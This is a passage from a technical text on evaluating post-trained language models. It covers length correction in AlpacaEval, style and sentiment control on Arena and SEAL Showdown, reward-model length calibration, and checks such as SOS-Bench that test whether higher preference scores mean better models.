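| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% → 15.8% | 9.2% → 19.3% | 12.8% → 22.0% |

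One sentence in the prompt could change GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate by more than 40 points. The correction reduced this range to about 10 points and removed nearly all of the effect for Mixtral. Dubois and colleagues measure this sensitivity, which they call gameability, as the standard deviation of a model's three win rates relative to their average. The correction lowered it from 25% to 10%.

The improvement is less clear for some of the weaker models. GPT-3.5 Turbo's win rates spanned 5.4 points before the correction and 6.2 points after it. The relative measure still improved, because the correction also raised all three win rates. Claude 2.1 could still gain 5 points by writing in more detail, enough to match the win rate of the June 2023 GPT-4's default answers.

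GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers still scored 8 points below its default ones after the correction. The regression may have removed too little of the length effect, or the concise answers may have left out something useful. The experiment changed length and content together, so it can't show how much of the remaining gap is an error.

The correction also reordered the leaderboard. The June 2023 GPT-4, which averaged 1,140 characters per answer compared with the baseline's 2,049, rose from a 15.8% win rate to 30.2% and gained 20 places. Snorkel's Mistral model, which was trained on preference data and averaged 2,616 characters, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places. Proprietary models generally rose, and open models with preference training had the largest falls. This fits the suspicion that some developers had tuned their models to the judge's bias toward long answers, though it doesn't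 prove intent.

### Agreement with Arena

Dubois and colleagues also compared their leaderboard with Arena's using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Correcting for length raised the correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models. AlpacaEval's documentation advertises the 0.98 correlation, a cost of under $10 and a running time of under three minutes.

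The increase is less certain than the two figures suggest. The same paper's bootstrap test gives it a p-value of 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with an August 2024 Arena ranking that included more models, and the correlation rose only from 0.944 to 0.953. It rose much more, from 0.917 to 0.969, when the Arena ranking was also adjusted for length. LMSYS (2024), which ran Arena at the time, had introduced such an adjustment of human votes, called style control. The correction therefore brings the judge closer to voters mainly when the voters' own preference for length is also removed.

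### Gaming the correction

Correcting for length creates new ways to cheat. Suppose a developer cuts every answer to a few characters, except those that are clearly better than the baseline's and about the same length. The model then loses almost every comparison in which its answer is short and wins those in which the lengths match. A regression would attribute the losses to length and predict a high win rate at equal length.

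Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers. The raw win rate was 3.7%, and the corrected one was 25.9%. They then added a penalty on large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model's weakness before attributing them to length. This lowered the attack's corrected win rate to 12.2% and hardly changed the scores of models that weren't gaming the metric. The attack's corrected win rate was still more than three times its raw one, so a leaderboard that accepts outside submissions should also inspect the answers.

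"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" compares its regression with two simpler corrections that users of the benchmark had proposed. The length-balanced win rate averages the model's win rate on prompts where its answer is longer than the baseline's and its win rate on prompts where its answer is shorter. The length-normalized win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average length difference.

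| Measure | Gameability | Points gained by cutting answers | Correlation with Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 26% | 0.0 | 0.94 |
| Length-controlled | 10% | 8.5 | 0.98 |
| Length-normalized | 15% | 3.6 | 0.96 |
| Length-balanced | 15% | 40.8 | 0.95 |

The length-balanced win rate is easy to exploit because one of its two groups may contain very few prompts. Someone gaming the metric needs only a few good long answers to do well on half of the score. Normalization resists this attack better than regression does, but its result is no longer a true win rate.

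### When length carries content

In the worked example, the correction lowered a win rate from 61% to 50%. The calculation would be the same whether the extra text was padding or a warning that the user needed. Hu and colleagues' experiments, in which human raters also preferred more detailed answers, suggest that the extra text is often useful. Dubois and colleagues chose to treat length as an undesirable influence on the verdict and list the comparison at equal length as a simplifying assumption.

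The method of estimating φ adds to the problem. The regression compares prompts on which a model wrote much more than the baseline with prompts on which it wrote only slightly more, and measures whether the judge preferred the longer answers. If a model writes more about subjects it answers well, the regression attributes some of the judge's preference for those answers to length, and the correction removes it. The difficulty term doesn't prevent this, because it has one value per prompt for all models and can't represent which subjects a particular model answers well.

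When a model's answers are nearly always longer than the baseline's, there are few comparisons at equal length to learn from, so the corrected win rate depends largely on the assumed shape of the curve. It is also a prediction about answers the model didn't write. The June 2023 GPT-4 has a corrected win rate of 30.2%, but when told to answer in detail, it won only 23.2% of comparisons. This is only a rough check, because those answers may still have been shorter than the baseline's. A team can easily test the prediction directly by asking its model for answers of about the baseline's length and checking whether the measured win rate matches the corrected one.

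In other cases, the correction is clearly needed. In an example from Hu and colleagues, the prompt asks whether a tweet is offensive. One answer is more than 500 words long, and the baseline's is much shorter. GPT-4 preferred the long answer, while people preferred the short one. When both answers were long, GPT-4 and the people agreed. It is sensible for a post-training team to report the raw win rate, the corrected win rate and the average length together, and to read some of the pairs when the two win rates lead to different conclusions about a change.

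### Biases outside the regression

Length is the only bias that AlpacaEval corrects. Its documentation reports that when only one of two answers had a list, GPT-4 preferred the one with the list 69% of the time, compared with 61% for people. If a new training run teaches a model to use more lists, the corrected win rate still includes any advantage the judge gives to lists. Dubois and colleagues note that other features can be added to the regression in the same way, but someone must first suspect a bias and find a way to measure it.

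Similarity to the judge is harder to measure than length. Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard*, the benchmark's official page, cautions that GPT-4 and Claude may favour models fine-tuned on their own outputs. The documentation gives two reasons for not correcting this possible bias. Fine-tuning on the judge's outputs didn't seem to affect win rates much, and three different judges (GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large) put five models in the same order. However, those five models were mostly far apart in strength, so the agreement is weak evidence that the judges would rank two variants of one model the same way.

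In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested the bias on models that were as alike as possible. They trained two copies of the pretrained Mistral 7B on the same 30,000 prompts, one with GPT-4o's answers and the other with Gemini 1.5's, and compared them on AlpacaEval. Only the judge differs between the rows below.

| Judge | Prefers the copy trained on GPT-4o | Prefers the copy trained on Gemini 1.5 |
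|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Llama 3.3 | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

The unrelated judge had no preference between the copies, while GPT-4o and Gemini each preferred the copy trained on its own answers. The choice of judge moved the result by 18 points, which is more than most new training methods gain. The effect didn't appear when one copy had learned from GPT-4o and the other from Llama 3.3. In that case, all three judges preferred the GPT-4o copy by similar margins. Li and colleagues also found more bias for smaller models, and suggest that these mainly learn surface features of their training data, such as format. A length term can't remove a preference for format or wording, so correcting for length doesn't replace using a judge from an unrelated family.

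### The main result of method papers

In 2024, researchers published many variants of direct preference optimization, and they needed a cheap way to show that a new one was better. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, are a prominent example. Their method drops the starting model from the training formula and uses the average log probability per token as the reward:

−log σ( (β/|y₁|) log π(y₁|x) − (β/|y₂|) log π(y₂|x) − margin ),

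where y₁ is the preferred answer, |y| is the number of tokens in an answer, and the margin is a fixed amount by which the preferred answer should lead. Dividing by the number of tokens discourages the model from growing wordier in training. Without this division, the length-controlled win rate of one Mistral model fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, and the model produced long, repetitive text.

The paper reports a length-controlled win rate of 72.4% for its best model, built on Google's Gemma 2 9B, compared with 55.0% for the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo and 40.5% for Claude 3 Opus. Taken literally, these win rates mean that a model with nine billion parameters was clearly better than the best commercial models of its time. On Arena, where people vote, the same model rose from 36th to 25th place and ranked first among models with fewer than ten billion parameters. The training had clearly helped,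 but 24 models still ranked above it.

Length can't explain the difference, because the Gemma model's answers averaged 1,833 characters and GPT-4 Turbo's averaged 1,802. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, its simple prompts probably make the best closed models look more similar to open ones than they are. The training may also have produced a style that the judge scores highly. Either way, the correction worked as designed, and the corrected win rate still overstated how good the model was.

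The correction did matter for comparisons between methods. These are the results for Mistral 7B Instruct with direct preference optimization (DPO), with CPO, a variant whose answers were about 50% longer than SimPO's on average, and with SimPO:

| Method | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard, raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.8% | 24.9% | 16.3% |
| CPO | 23.8% | 28.8% | 22.6% |
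| SimPO | 32.1% | 34.8% | 21.0% |

On AlpacaEval, CPO beats DPO on raw win rate but loses to it after the length correction. In the figures Meng and colleagues reported, the correction also cuts SimPO's lead over DPO by almost half, from 9.9 points to 5.3. CPO beats SimPO on Arena-Hard, which had no length correction in this version, so the winner can depend on which of the three win rates a paper reports.

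Researchers continued to use AlpacaEval in 2025. Huang and colleagues made the length-controlled win rate the main measure in their training experiments, and Li and colleagues used AlpacaEval's prompts alongside Arena-Hard's. But AlpacaEval has largely fallen out of use as a public ranking. According to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a glossary entry by the software vendor Klu, the last official leaderboard dates from 27 December 2024. The tracker site LLM Stats lists scores for only four models, the highest being 62.7% for IBM's small Granite 3.3 8B. Developers of leading models evidently no longer compete on it. Academic papers may well keep reporting the win rate for longer, because researchers need to compare new methods with older ones on the same measure.

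### Correcting the reward before training

The length-controlled win rate corrects only a model's score, so a model trained with a reward model that prefers long answers will still write too much. Huang and colleagues therefore correct the reward before using it in training.

A common remedy is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward for every character. The same penalty works poorly across reward models because their scales differ widely. A penalty of 0.001 per character is substantial for a model whose rewards run from −4 to 4, but it had no visible effect on Eurus-RM-7B, whose rewards run into the hundreds.

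Huang and colleagues instead estimate the effect of length from the rewards themselves. They assume that a reward is the sum of the answer's true quality and a bonus that depends only on its length. They score a large batch of answers, fit a smooth curve r̂ through the rewards plotted against length, and subtract the curve:

corrected reward = r(x, y) − r̂(length of y).

Suppose that answers of 1,000 characters have an average reward of 1.0 and answers of 2,000 characters an average of 1.5. A 2,000-character answer then has to score more than 0.5 above a 1,000-character one to count as better. The correction doesn't assume that the bonus grows evenly with length. Correcting 300,000 rewards takes about 30 seconds on one processor. AlpacaEval's regression can't make this correction directly, because it requires the model and prompt for each answer, which general reward data often lacks.

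To test the method in training, they took five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, scored them with a reward model, and paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest for direct preference optimization. The table shows the results with the reward model FsfairX. The last column is the average over eight other benchmarks, including tests of knowledge, maths and instruction following.

| Model and reward | Length-controlled win rate | Average characters | Other benchmarks |
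|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before training | 23.9% | 1,967 | 62.7 |
| with original reward | 41.8% | 2,404 | 60.5 |
| with fixed length penalty | 50.0% | 1,989 | 61.8 |
| with corrected reward | 51.4% | 1,867 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, before training | 47.0% | 1,521 | 63.7 |
| with original reward | 62.8% | 2,365 | 58.9 |
| with fixed length penalty | 67.5% | 1,491 | 60.5 |
| with corrected reward | 69.5% | 1,798 | 60.8 |

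The corrected reward gave better win rates and shorter answers than the original. But the simple penalty achieved most of that gain, including 8 of the nearly 10 points for Llama. The curve's main advantage is that it needs no tuning for each reward model.

The win rates are also not an independent test, since both they and the reward are corrected for length. The other benchmarks are better evidence. Preference training lowered all of their averages, but Llama lost 0.8 points with the corrected reward and 2.2 points with the original.

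Huang and colleagues also applied the method to 33 reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. The average score rose by 2.9 points, or 3.1 points when they combined the method with the fixed penalty. But always choosing the shorter answer is right 60% of the time on the whole benchmark and 90% on its hardest chat questions, so any method that reduces reward models' bias toward long answers will raise their scores there. The best results came from subtracting 1.4 times the estimated length effect, which left the reward models with a slight bias toward short answers. Correcting for length and markdown together gained 2.6 points, slightly less than correcting for length alone, perhaps because long answers also tend to have more formatting.

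The method assumes that, over a broad set of prompts, longer answers are no better on average than shorter ones. If they are better, the curve reflects real differences in quality, and subtracting it teaches the model to leave things out. Huang and colleagues allow for this with a constant that sets how much of the curve to subtract. With 60% of the curve subtracted, Llama's answers averaged 2,194 characters and its length-controlled win rate was 48.1%. A team can't use that win rate to choose the constant, because it doesn't count the value of content that comes with length. The team would need people to compare the longer and shorter answers on the kinds of request its users send.

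## Correcting human votes for style

Human voters also tend to choose longer answers. In August 2024 LMSYS introduced style control, which removes the influence of length and formatting from the Arena ranking. Deciding what to remove is harder with people than with a model judge, because a model judge's choices can be checked against human votes. If GPT-4 chooses answers with bullet points more often than people do, the difference is an error, but there is no similar standard for correcting people's own preference for bullet points.

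### The added terms

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds to Arena's regression four terms that describe how the two answers differ in appearance:

log-odds that A wins = s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄.

The four z's compare the two answers' length in tokens and their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Fitting the model estimates the strengths and the four γ's together. When two answers match in length and formatting, every z is zero, so the predicted result depends only on s_A − s_B.

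Each z starts from the ratio

(A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count).

If two responses have 500 and 520 tokens, the ratio of the difference to the total is 20/1020, or 0.02. If they have 20 and 40 tokens, the difference is still 20, but the ratio is 20/60, or 0.33. A reader would also see a bigger difference in the second pair. AlpacaEval's length term would be the same for both pairs because it depends on the absolute difference. LMSYS then normalizes the ratios so that the coefficients of different features are comparable.

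Unlike AlpacaEval's regression, style control uses one set of γ's for all models and all voters. LMSYS fitted them in three ways:

| Feature | Length and formatting | Formatting only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | – |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.056 | – |

Length is the dominant style factor. If normalizing means dividing by the standard deviation, as it usually does, an answer that is one standard deviation longer gains 0.249 in log-odds. This equals 43 Arena points and raises the chance of winning an even battle from 50% to 56%. The same increase in the number of lists adds about 5 points. Lists look much more important when the regression omits length, because long answers tend to contain more of them.

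The correction changed some ranks a lot. Before it, four of the models below shared sixth place.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

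The two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, had ranked as high as they did partly because of how their answers were presented. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to tie for first place with ChatGPT-4o-latest, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th. LMSYS also lists Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but it gained only one place on hard prompts and none overall.

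### Tone and emojis

Models became chattier over the following months. In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emojis and the tone of each answer to the regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted answers into five tones, from very negative (angry or sarcastic) to very positive (enthusiastic and cheerful), under instructions to ignore the user's messages. Chen, Chiang and colleagues call the extended method sentiment control.

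| Feature | With length and formatting | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Emojis | −0.004 | −0.005 |

Voters favoured warm answers over neutral ones, but the largest coefficient for tone was less than a fifth of the one for length (0.238) in the same fit. Emojis made almost no difference once the regression included tone.

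Chen and colleagues also report win rates that aren't adjusted for answer length or model strength, and these make the effect of tone look larger. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But if newer models are both better and more positive in tone, positive answers will win more often even if tone itself has no effect on votes.

Grok-3 fell in the corrected ranking, as did an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had customized for human preference, according to an Arena statement quoted by Willison (2025). Claude 3.7, whose tone is more subdued, rose.

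Surprisingly, very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues suspect that these battles often began with a request such as "Roast me", which a rude answer fulfills better than a mildly disapproving one. If so, the harsh tone is part of the task, and a correction for tone would wrongly treat it as mere style.

### From an option to the default

Style control began as an optional view of the leaderboard. An undated copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, still gives the uncorrected rank in its main column. The copy appears to date from early 2025, judging by the models it lists. Grok-3 ranks first in the main column and third in the style-controlled column beside it.

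Style control had become the default for Arena's other rankings by 26 August 2025. On that day Arena announced that its search ranking would use ordinary Bradley-Terry by default while staff studied how style affects votes on search answers, an exception that makes sense only if the other rankings already used style control. The switch probably came between early 2025 and mid-July, because it does not appear in the changelog, which starts in mid-July 2025. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena's policy page, explains that staff have logged changes of method there only since that month.

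The text scores from late 2026 should already exclude the effects of length and formatting, so the win probabilities calculated from them describe battles between answers of similar length and format. A model that writes long answers may have a higher actual win rate than the one calculated from its score.

Most later changes concern which votes count and how much. In July 2025 Arena began giving less weight to battles that occur often, so that models with many votes don't dominate the fit. It also capped votes on very common prompts, which removed about 10% of all votes, and discarded conversations in which users tried to make a model reveal its name. That September it began dropping votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. The position and same-developer terms added in May 2026 work like the style terms. The company has also released its ranking code, described in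 LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, so outsiders can refit the regression on published votes.

Chen and colleagues announced that sentiment control would soon come to every category of the leaderboard. The changelog has no entry for it up to late October 2026, so tone probably still affects the default score.

### SEAL Showdown's voters

Scale AI's rival ranking provides a check because it uses different voters and a somewhat different regression. According to the *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), people chat with a model of their choice in Scale's own application, which occasionally offers a comparison. Those who accept see a second answer next to the one from their current model, with no model names shown.

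Scale verifies its users and allows each person one account. Their median age is 31, and almost nine in ten attended college or university, so they don't represent the general public either. About 60% took part in three battles or fewer, and people with fewer than 20 battles account for 95% of the total.

Scale's regression has terms for the differences between the answers in number of tokens, number of markdown elements and loading time. Another term marks the model the user was already talking to. Scale uses the plain difference in tokens, while Arena uses a ratio.

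Showdown's users also favoured length. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won only 20%. These are raw shares again, so they include any real advantage of models that write more. Users also preferred richer formatting and, less predictably, answers that took longer to load. These are some of the ranks before and after each correction, as of September 2025:

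| Model | No control | Loading time | Length | Markdown | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The two Gemini models wrote the longest answers and lost the most from the length correction. OpenAI's o3 rose four places when Scale corrected for markdown alone. Its API often returned plain text, which Scale displayed unchanged. The correction is well justified here, because the missing formatting came from how Scale connected to the model, and a user of another application might never encounter it.

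The loading-time term is harder to defend. Scale suggests that people take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but adds that some unmeasured factor could also explain the pattern. For example, the model may have thought longer and given a better answer. In Scale's data, the thinking versions of Claude beat the ordinary versions on difficult prompts. Correcting for loading time may therefore penalize a model for thinking that improved its answers.

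### Confounder or part of the product

LMSYS calls length a confounder, but concedes that the definition is partly a matter of interpretation. A confounder usually means a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. Age, for example, confounds a comparison of two hospitals if one of them treats older patients. On Arena, post-training leads a model to write longer answers, and these may win votes. Length is therefore one of the ways training affects the score, which statisticians call a mediator. Removing its effect is legitimate, but it changes the question from how much people like the model's answers to how much they would like them if those answers matched the opponent's in length and format.

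There are good reasons to leave style in the score. The style chapter of a Manning book on reinforcement learning from human feedback calls style an endless source of human value and argues that a model that is simply more fun provides value. Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, estimated that improvements in models' intelligence account for 61% of the average Arena user's gain from better models, and for 71% in coding. The rest comes from other qualities, though not necessarily all from style.

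Some of the preference for length also looks like taste. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people said they wanted with the answers they rated highly. Length carried the most weight in the ratings, although the survey never mentioned it. In comments, 32% of participants praised detail and 12% praised brevity. People who often asked for shorter answers in other conversations also rewarded length less, as expected if the ratings reflect taste. A single length coefficient for everyone averages over these differences.

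In other settings, voters' liking for style seems to lead them to choose worse answers. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the winners in comparisons of clinical answers were systematically longer but no better on the measures that matter for safety, and that the models people preferred tended to do worse on those measures. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), Wu and Aji showed deliberately flawed answers to crowd workers, experts and model judges. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Some voters may not read both answers to the end, according to *compar:IA* (2026), an account of the French government's arena.

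The case for correcting votes for style is strongest when the reader can't judge the content of the answer. A patient who asks about a drug interaction, for example, can't tell from a tidy list whether the third item is wrong. Someone who asks for a funny birthday poem is the best authority on whether it is funny, and a warm tone is part of what they wanted, so there is less reason to correct their vote. Arena's regression nevertheless applies the same γ's to both requests.

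### Why more votes can't settle it

Even correcting only for style that doesn't improve an answer requires knowing how much that style affects votes. Suppose a model faces the same opponent in 200 battles over logic puzzles, and the opponent always gives a short answer. In 100 battles the model works the puzzle out in full, and it wins 70 of them. In the other 100 it just states a result, and it wins 50.

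Voters may be impressed by long answers without checking the solution, or they may check every time and find that the model is right more often when it works the puzzle out. Both explanations would produce the same record of lengths and votes, so any regression on that record gives the same coefficient. The model's win rate is 60% overall and 50% at equal length, so the correction removes 70 Arena points. That is right if voters were only impressed by length, but if they checked, it removes credit for correct answers. LMSYS itself gives step-by-step reasoning as an example of this problem. Millions more votes would make the coefficient more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is correct.

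Comparing models of equal strength doesn't solve the problem either. Liu (2026) used 11 features of style, such as word count, paragraphs and bold text, to predict the winners in a public set of about 140,000 Arena battles. Style alone reached an AUC of 0.656 over all valid battles, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. Between closely matched models it reached 0.585, compared with 0.53 for knowing which models were competing. Liu concludes that formatting decides close contests, but an AUC of 0.585 is weak, and the better answer to a particular prompt may also be the longer or better organized one, even when the two models are equally good on average.

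*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyzes about 137,000 decisive votes on 116 models from the French arena. It separates stylistic differences between models from those between answers by the same model, and adds measures of readability, vocabulary and sentence structure. Bold text and a varied vocabulary had the most stable association with votes. Voters may like a varied vocabulary as a matter of style, or the variety may come from answers that contain more information.

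### Restyling the same answer

An experiment could separate the two explanations. A site would rewrite an answer in another style, keeping its content the same, and choose at random which version a voter compares with a rival's answer. Over many battles, both versions would have the same mix of voters, prompts and opponents, so any difference in their win rates must come from the restyling. The site could use this measured effect in its regression instead of the coefficient estimated from ordinary votes.

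Formatting would be easy to vary separately from content, since the site could show the same text with or without headers and bold type. Varying tone would require rewriting the answer and checking that no facts changed. Length would be the hardest to vary, because an answer can hardly be shortened much without losing content, and padding it produces text that no good model would write.

LMSYS said in August 2024 that it looked forward to running randomized trials of length and markdown. Arena's changelog doesn't report one up to late October 2026. The existing experiments each lack something:

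- Soumik's comparison of markdown with plain text had only two human readers.
- *Beyond the Surface* (2025) rewrote answers in other styles with nearly the same content, and then had model judges score them.
- In *Towards Self-Contained Answers* (2024), crowd workers chose between an original answer and rewrites of it, but the rewrites added explanations or a follow-up question. Some workers preferred the original for its brevity and others wanted the extra information.
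- Wu and Aji controlled the flaws in their answers, so their experiment measures how people weigh errors against length and grammar rather than the effect of style alone.

A large trial on a public arena would show how many votes bold type wins by itself. People could still disagree about whether those votes should count. Asking the same readers a question about the content afterwards would help, since there is a good case for counting the votes formatting wins if it helps readers find and remember the right information.

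### Features the regression leaves out

Style control removes only the effects of the features it includes. Suppose post-training makes a model sound warmer, and the warmth adds 0.1 to its log-odds of winning an average battle. A regression without a term for tone will include that 0.1 in its estimate of the model's strength, raising the model's score by 17 Arena points. Only 26 points separated the first and tenth models in the text ranking of November 2026.

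Developers have many such features to choose from, including tone, vocabulary and paragraph breaks. Training a preference for one of them takes little data. *From Lists to Emojis* found that biased examples making up less than 1% of the training data were enough to introduce a significant format bias, and that models can exploit such biases to rank higher on AlpacaEval and Arena.

A model can still benefit from the style features that the correction includes. If the opponent's answer has no bold text, the ratio is (1 − 0)/(1 + 0) = 1 for one bold phrase and (30 − 0)/(30 + 0) = 1 for 30. The correction is the same, so if voters like the extra 29 phrases, the model keeps the benefit. A developer could also train a model to write longer answers only on subjects where voters reward length more than average, because the shared coefficient would remove only part of the gain.

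A team that keeps whichever variants win the most style-controlled votes will select for any appealing feature that the regression omits, even if no one on the team intends to cheat or has noticed the feature. Teams that have votes on their own variants can check for this with Arena's published code by adding a term for whatever their training changed, such as tone, and seeing how much of the improvement remains. They would still have to decide whether the part of the improvement that disappears was worth having.

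## Checking whether a higher preference score means a better model

Correcting for length and style removes some reasons to doubt a preference score, but it can't show that the remaining gain means the model is more useful. A post-training team needs evidence from outside the score to show that. It can test the old and new versions on questions with known answers, or ask experts to check a sample of the verdicts. If the team plans to use the score as a training signal, it can also train a model on it and examine the resulting model.

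### Questions with known answers

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked whether model judges' preferences correlate with progress on more concrete measures. They built SOS-Bench, which combines 19 existing benchmarks, with 152,380 questions in total, into three groups. The world knowledge group includes maths, coding, reasoning and science. The instruction-following group checks whether an answer meets explicit requirements in the prompt. The safety group covers toxic language, social bias, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) and needless refusals of harmless requests.

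The three groups stand loosely for honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness, a common trio of goals for assistants. Feuer and colleagues concede that there is more to honesty than knowledge, and argue only that a model can't tell the truth if it doesn't know it. The groups also differ in size. Safety accounts for 85% of the questions and instruction following for 740 questions. The error bars are about ±0.3 points for safety and ±3.5 for instruction following, so a two-point change is detectable in safety but not in instruction following.

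Before using SOS-Bench, the researchers compared how four existing measures scored eight leading models. LiveBench and HELM consist mainly of questions with known answers.

| Pair of measures | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard and Arena | 0.81 |
| HELM and Arena | 0.68 |
| LiveBench and Arena | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 |

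The two preference measures agree with each other, as do the two sets of tests, but the preference measures agree less with the tests. Feuer and colleagues make a stronger claim in their abstract, that judge preferences do not correlate with concrete measures, but eight models are too few to establish this. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.40 over eight models is compatible with a true value from about −0.4 to 0.9.

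### What preference training changed

Stronger evidence comes from models that differ only in their post-training. Feuer and colleagues took versions of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on three collections of example answers, and compared each with a version that had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO). The last column is the win rate on Arena-Hard, judged by a GPT-4 model.

| Training | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
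|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu mix | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Tülu mix + DPO | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Magpie + DPO | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| UltraChat + DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8 |

Preference training raised the judge's score every time, and more than doubled it in two of the three cases. World knowledge fell every time. Instruction following moved by less than its error bar, and only the Magpie model became much safer. (The paper gives two safety scores for the last model, 48.5 and 46.8, so its small gain is doubtful.)

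The comparison between Tülu and Magpie matters more for a team choosing what to train on. After preference training, the Magpie model wins 40.8% of its Arena-Hard comparisons and the Tülu model wins 12.4%, but the Tülu model is better on all three concrete measures. A team that looked only at the judge's results would pick the Magpie model. The choice of training method raises a similar problem. Of five preference methods tested on the UltraChat model, IPO had the highest Arena-Hard score but the lowest scores for knowledge and instruction following. No method improved on the starting model in all three measures.

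Supervised fine-tuning had a larger effect on the concrete measures than preference training did. The size of the fine-tuning dataset was the best predictor of a model's results, and varied prompts also helped. A model fine-tuned on 400,000 maths examples scored 3.3 on maths, while Meta's general-purpose Llama 3 Instruct, with about three million examples, scored 13.8. Mistral 7B models showed the same trend more weakly. This part of the study is mostly observational, as different groups assembled the datasets, which differ in quality and variety as well as size.

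Fixed tests have their own sources of error. A chat model is trained with special markup around each turn of a conversation, and many exact-answer benchmarks don't supply it correctly. When Feuer and colleagues ran one Mistral model with the wrong markup, its LiveBench average fell from 14.1 to 3.8. Changing how another model's words were sampled moved its average by about three points. Both effects are larger than the loss of knowledge in the table. A team therefore has to use the same markup and sampling settings for the two versions, and should read some failed answers before concluding that a model has forgotten something.

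### Planting errors in good answers

To test what influences the judge, Feuer and colleagues altered answers from the preference-trained Magpie model and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. For one version, they changed one important fact in each answer by hand. For the others, they instructed GPT-4o mini to rewrite the answers without changing the facts.

| Change to every answer | Loss of Arena-Hard score |
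|---|---|
| Repetitive vocabulary | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The sizes of these changes aren't comparable. In one example, the answer is a long plan for a chatbot that reads spreadsheets and PDF files. The version with wrong information reverses the advice to normalize the extracted data and leaves the rest of the plan unchanged. The sarcastic version changes nearly every line, and the compressed version drops explanations that a beginner might need. Still, the 13% drop is worrying even without a comparison, because a model could give wrong information in every answer and keep 87% of its score.

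Asking the judge to rate correctness separately doesn't solve the problem. In another test, the judges rated five criteria before giving an overall verdict. Averaged over four judges, a model's overall score had a correlation of 0.999 with its rating for style, 0.96 with completeness, 0.88 with correctness, 0.73 with safety and 0.11 with conciseness. Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges put style first. But in their factor analysis, GPT-4o's ratings for style, completeness and correctness mostly rose and fell together, so the judge may instead form one general impression and rate the criteria to match. In either case, its rating for correctness isn't independent evidence that an answer is correct.

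### Testing a reward model by training on it

Researchers usually evaluate a reward model by counting how often it scores the answer labeled as better in a fixed dataset above the alternative. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) described it as an open question whether this accuracy predicts the quality of a model trained on the reward. The direct way to find out is to train a model with each reward model and test the results, but this takes far too much compute to do for every candidate.

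In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), from the Berkeley group behind Arena, trained a language model with each of nine reward models and collected human votes on the results. They did this once to learn which less expensive measurements could replace the training and voting. The resulting benchmark is called Preference Proxy Evaluations.

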